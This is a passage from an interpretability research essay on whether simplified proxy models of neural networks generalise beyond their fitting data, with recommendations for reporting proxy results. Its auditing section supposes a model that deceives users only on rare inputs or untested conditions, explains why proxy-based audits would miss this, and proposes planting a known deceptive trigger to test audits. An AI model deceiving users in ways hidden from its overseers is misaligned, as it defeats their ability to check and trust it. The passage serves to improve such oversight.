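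These differences matter for prediction because, as *Dead Salmons* points out, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit on unseen data. Researchers can therefore keep several explanations that passed, find an input for which their predictions differ, and run the original network on it. For example, the 85 XOR circuits agree on inputs of 0 and 1, but some might differ on an input of 0.5.

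### Algorithms in the network's own terms

A more optimistic view comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require a translation $\tau$ from the network's states to the algorithm's and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that

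$$\tau(\text{Run}(\text{network after intervention } i)) = \text{Run}(\text{algorithm after intervention } \omega(i))$$

In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as changing the algorithm in the corresponding way.

The main example is a task with two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then checks whether the two results agree. If a network carries out this algorithm, changing its internal value for "the faces are the same" from true to false should change the answer.

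The definition is very permissive. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem which implies that, under mild conditions, a large enough network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for that task if any translation is allowed. They accept this result and conclude that carrying out an algorithm in this minimal sense does not always explain behaviour. For an explanation to guide prediction, the algorithm must be "encoded via vehicles native to how the system works".

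Suppose a child has solved the task with faces and now gets arrows that point up or down. If the child used a general notion of sameness for the faces, they can compare the arrows in the same way, and we should expect them to succeed. A contrived translation that happens to work for every combination of faces gives us no basis for predicting how the child will do with arrows.

Huang and colleagues' forecasts support this view. They used an internal variable found on familiar prompts to predict whether a model would answer altered prompts correctly. But Li and colleagues made useful forecasts from attention patterns that their models did not always need, so a useful forecast doesn't have to be based on the network's own algorithm. An explanation in the network's own terms can also fail, as the low-rank bracket proxy did on new structures even though it used directions from the head's own queries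 and keys.

It is also hard to know in advance which terms the network itself uses. If the child failed with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the internal value had represented sameness only within a limited domain. That correction is sensible, but if researchers can always make it afterwards, the theory makes no firm prediction. Restricting the translations to linear ones helps somewhat, and many successful studies have done so. However, Geiger and colleagues warn that the methods for finding such variables can overfit the inputs used in the search.

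Researchers could make the view testable by fixing the permitted translations before locating the variable on familiar inputs. On a first batch of new inputs, they would check whether the variable takes the right values and whether changing it has the expected effects. If the variable passes both checks, they would use it to predict the model's outputs on a second batch before running the model. A failure on the first batch would show whether the model had stopped computing the variable correctly or had stopped using it.

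### Can an auditor clear a model by examining its proxy?

Suppose a model deceives its users on one input in 10,000, and its proxy never does but agrees with it on everything else. The two then agree on 99.99% of inputs. An auditor who examined only the proxy would be right that it has no deceptive mechanism but wrong to conclude that the original has none. Testing the pair on 10,000 random inputs would miss the disagreement 37% of the time. If the model deceives only in circumstances that never occur in the test data, no amount of such testing will reveal the disagreement.

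The way researchers build proxies makes this more likely. They usually keep what matters on the fitting data and discard the rest, so they will probably discard a mechanism that is inactive there. Friedman and colleagues note a similar problem in research on the retina. Early studies used simple stimuli such as bars and grids, which could not have revealed the cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Researchers discovered those cells in later work with more natural scenes.

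Even a known safety-related feature may be limited to one kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Finding a deceptive mechanism in a proxy is more useful than finding none. The mechanism might exist only in the proxy, like the memorized datapoints in some transcoders, but the auditor can look for it in the original model and intervene there. If the auditor finds nothing suspicious in the proxy, they have no particular component to check.

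Auditors could test whether a proxy would reveal deception by training a copy of the model to deceive under a known condition, then building a proxy of the copy from data that doesn't include the condition. If this proxy lacks the deceptive mechanism, then finding no such mechanism in a proxy of the real model is little evidence that the model lacks one. If the proxy retains the mechanism, finding none in the real model's proxy is somewhat reassuring, although a deliberately planted mechanism may be easier to preserve than one that arose in ordinary training.

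### What researchers should report

A report on a proxy should first describe the data used to fit the proxy, including the number of examples and how the researchers chose them. Anani and colleagues note that replacing examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The report should also state the choices made in the analysis, such as what replaced the deleted signals. *Explanation Multiplicity* shows why disclosing these choices is especially important when a company files an explanation with a regulator, who may not realise that another reasonable analysis would have given a different explanation.

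The report should also include results on held-out structures and state exactly how these differ from the fitting data. Separate scores for new arrangements, greater length and greater depth are more informative than one score for "new data". The one-hot bracket proxy would have passed the tests on new arrangements and greater length but failed the test on greater depth. Researchers should write down their predictions before running these tests, because an explanation adjusted afterwards can fit almost any result.

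An evaluation should separately report how often the proxy matches the original on inputs the original gets wrong, and how many such inputs there are. The bracket models made no errors on familiar structures, so that test set could not show whether a proxy would reproduce their errors. They made thousands of errors on the depth set, so the comparison is possible there.

Fitting several proxies to one network with different random seeds tests whether the explanation is stable, and training several networks with different seeds tests whether it applies to that kind of network or only to one example. Friedman and colleagues used three networks for each task, whereas Wen and colleagues compared attention patterns across 40.

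A network with random weights is a useful control. *Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, a simple probe could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a language model with random weights. If a method finds an equally convincing mechanism in a random network, its result for the trained network is weak evidence of anything the trained network learned.

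Finally, an average can hide the worst cases. If 1% of the test strings share a structure, a proxy that fails on all of them and is right on the rest still scores 99%. The report should give the lowest score for any group of inputs and the size of that group, since small groups can score badly by chance. It should also describe the worst disagreement found by a deliberate search and how long the search ran, since a longer search can find far worse cases, as it did for Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition.
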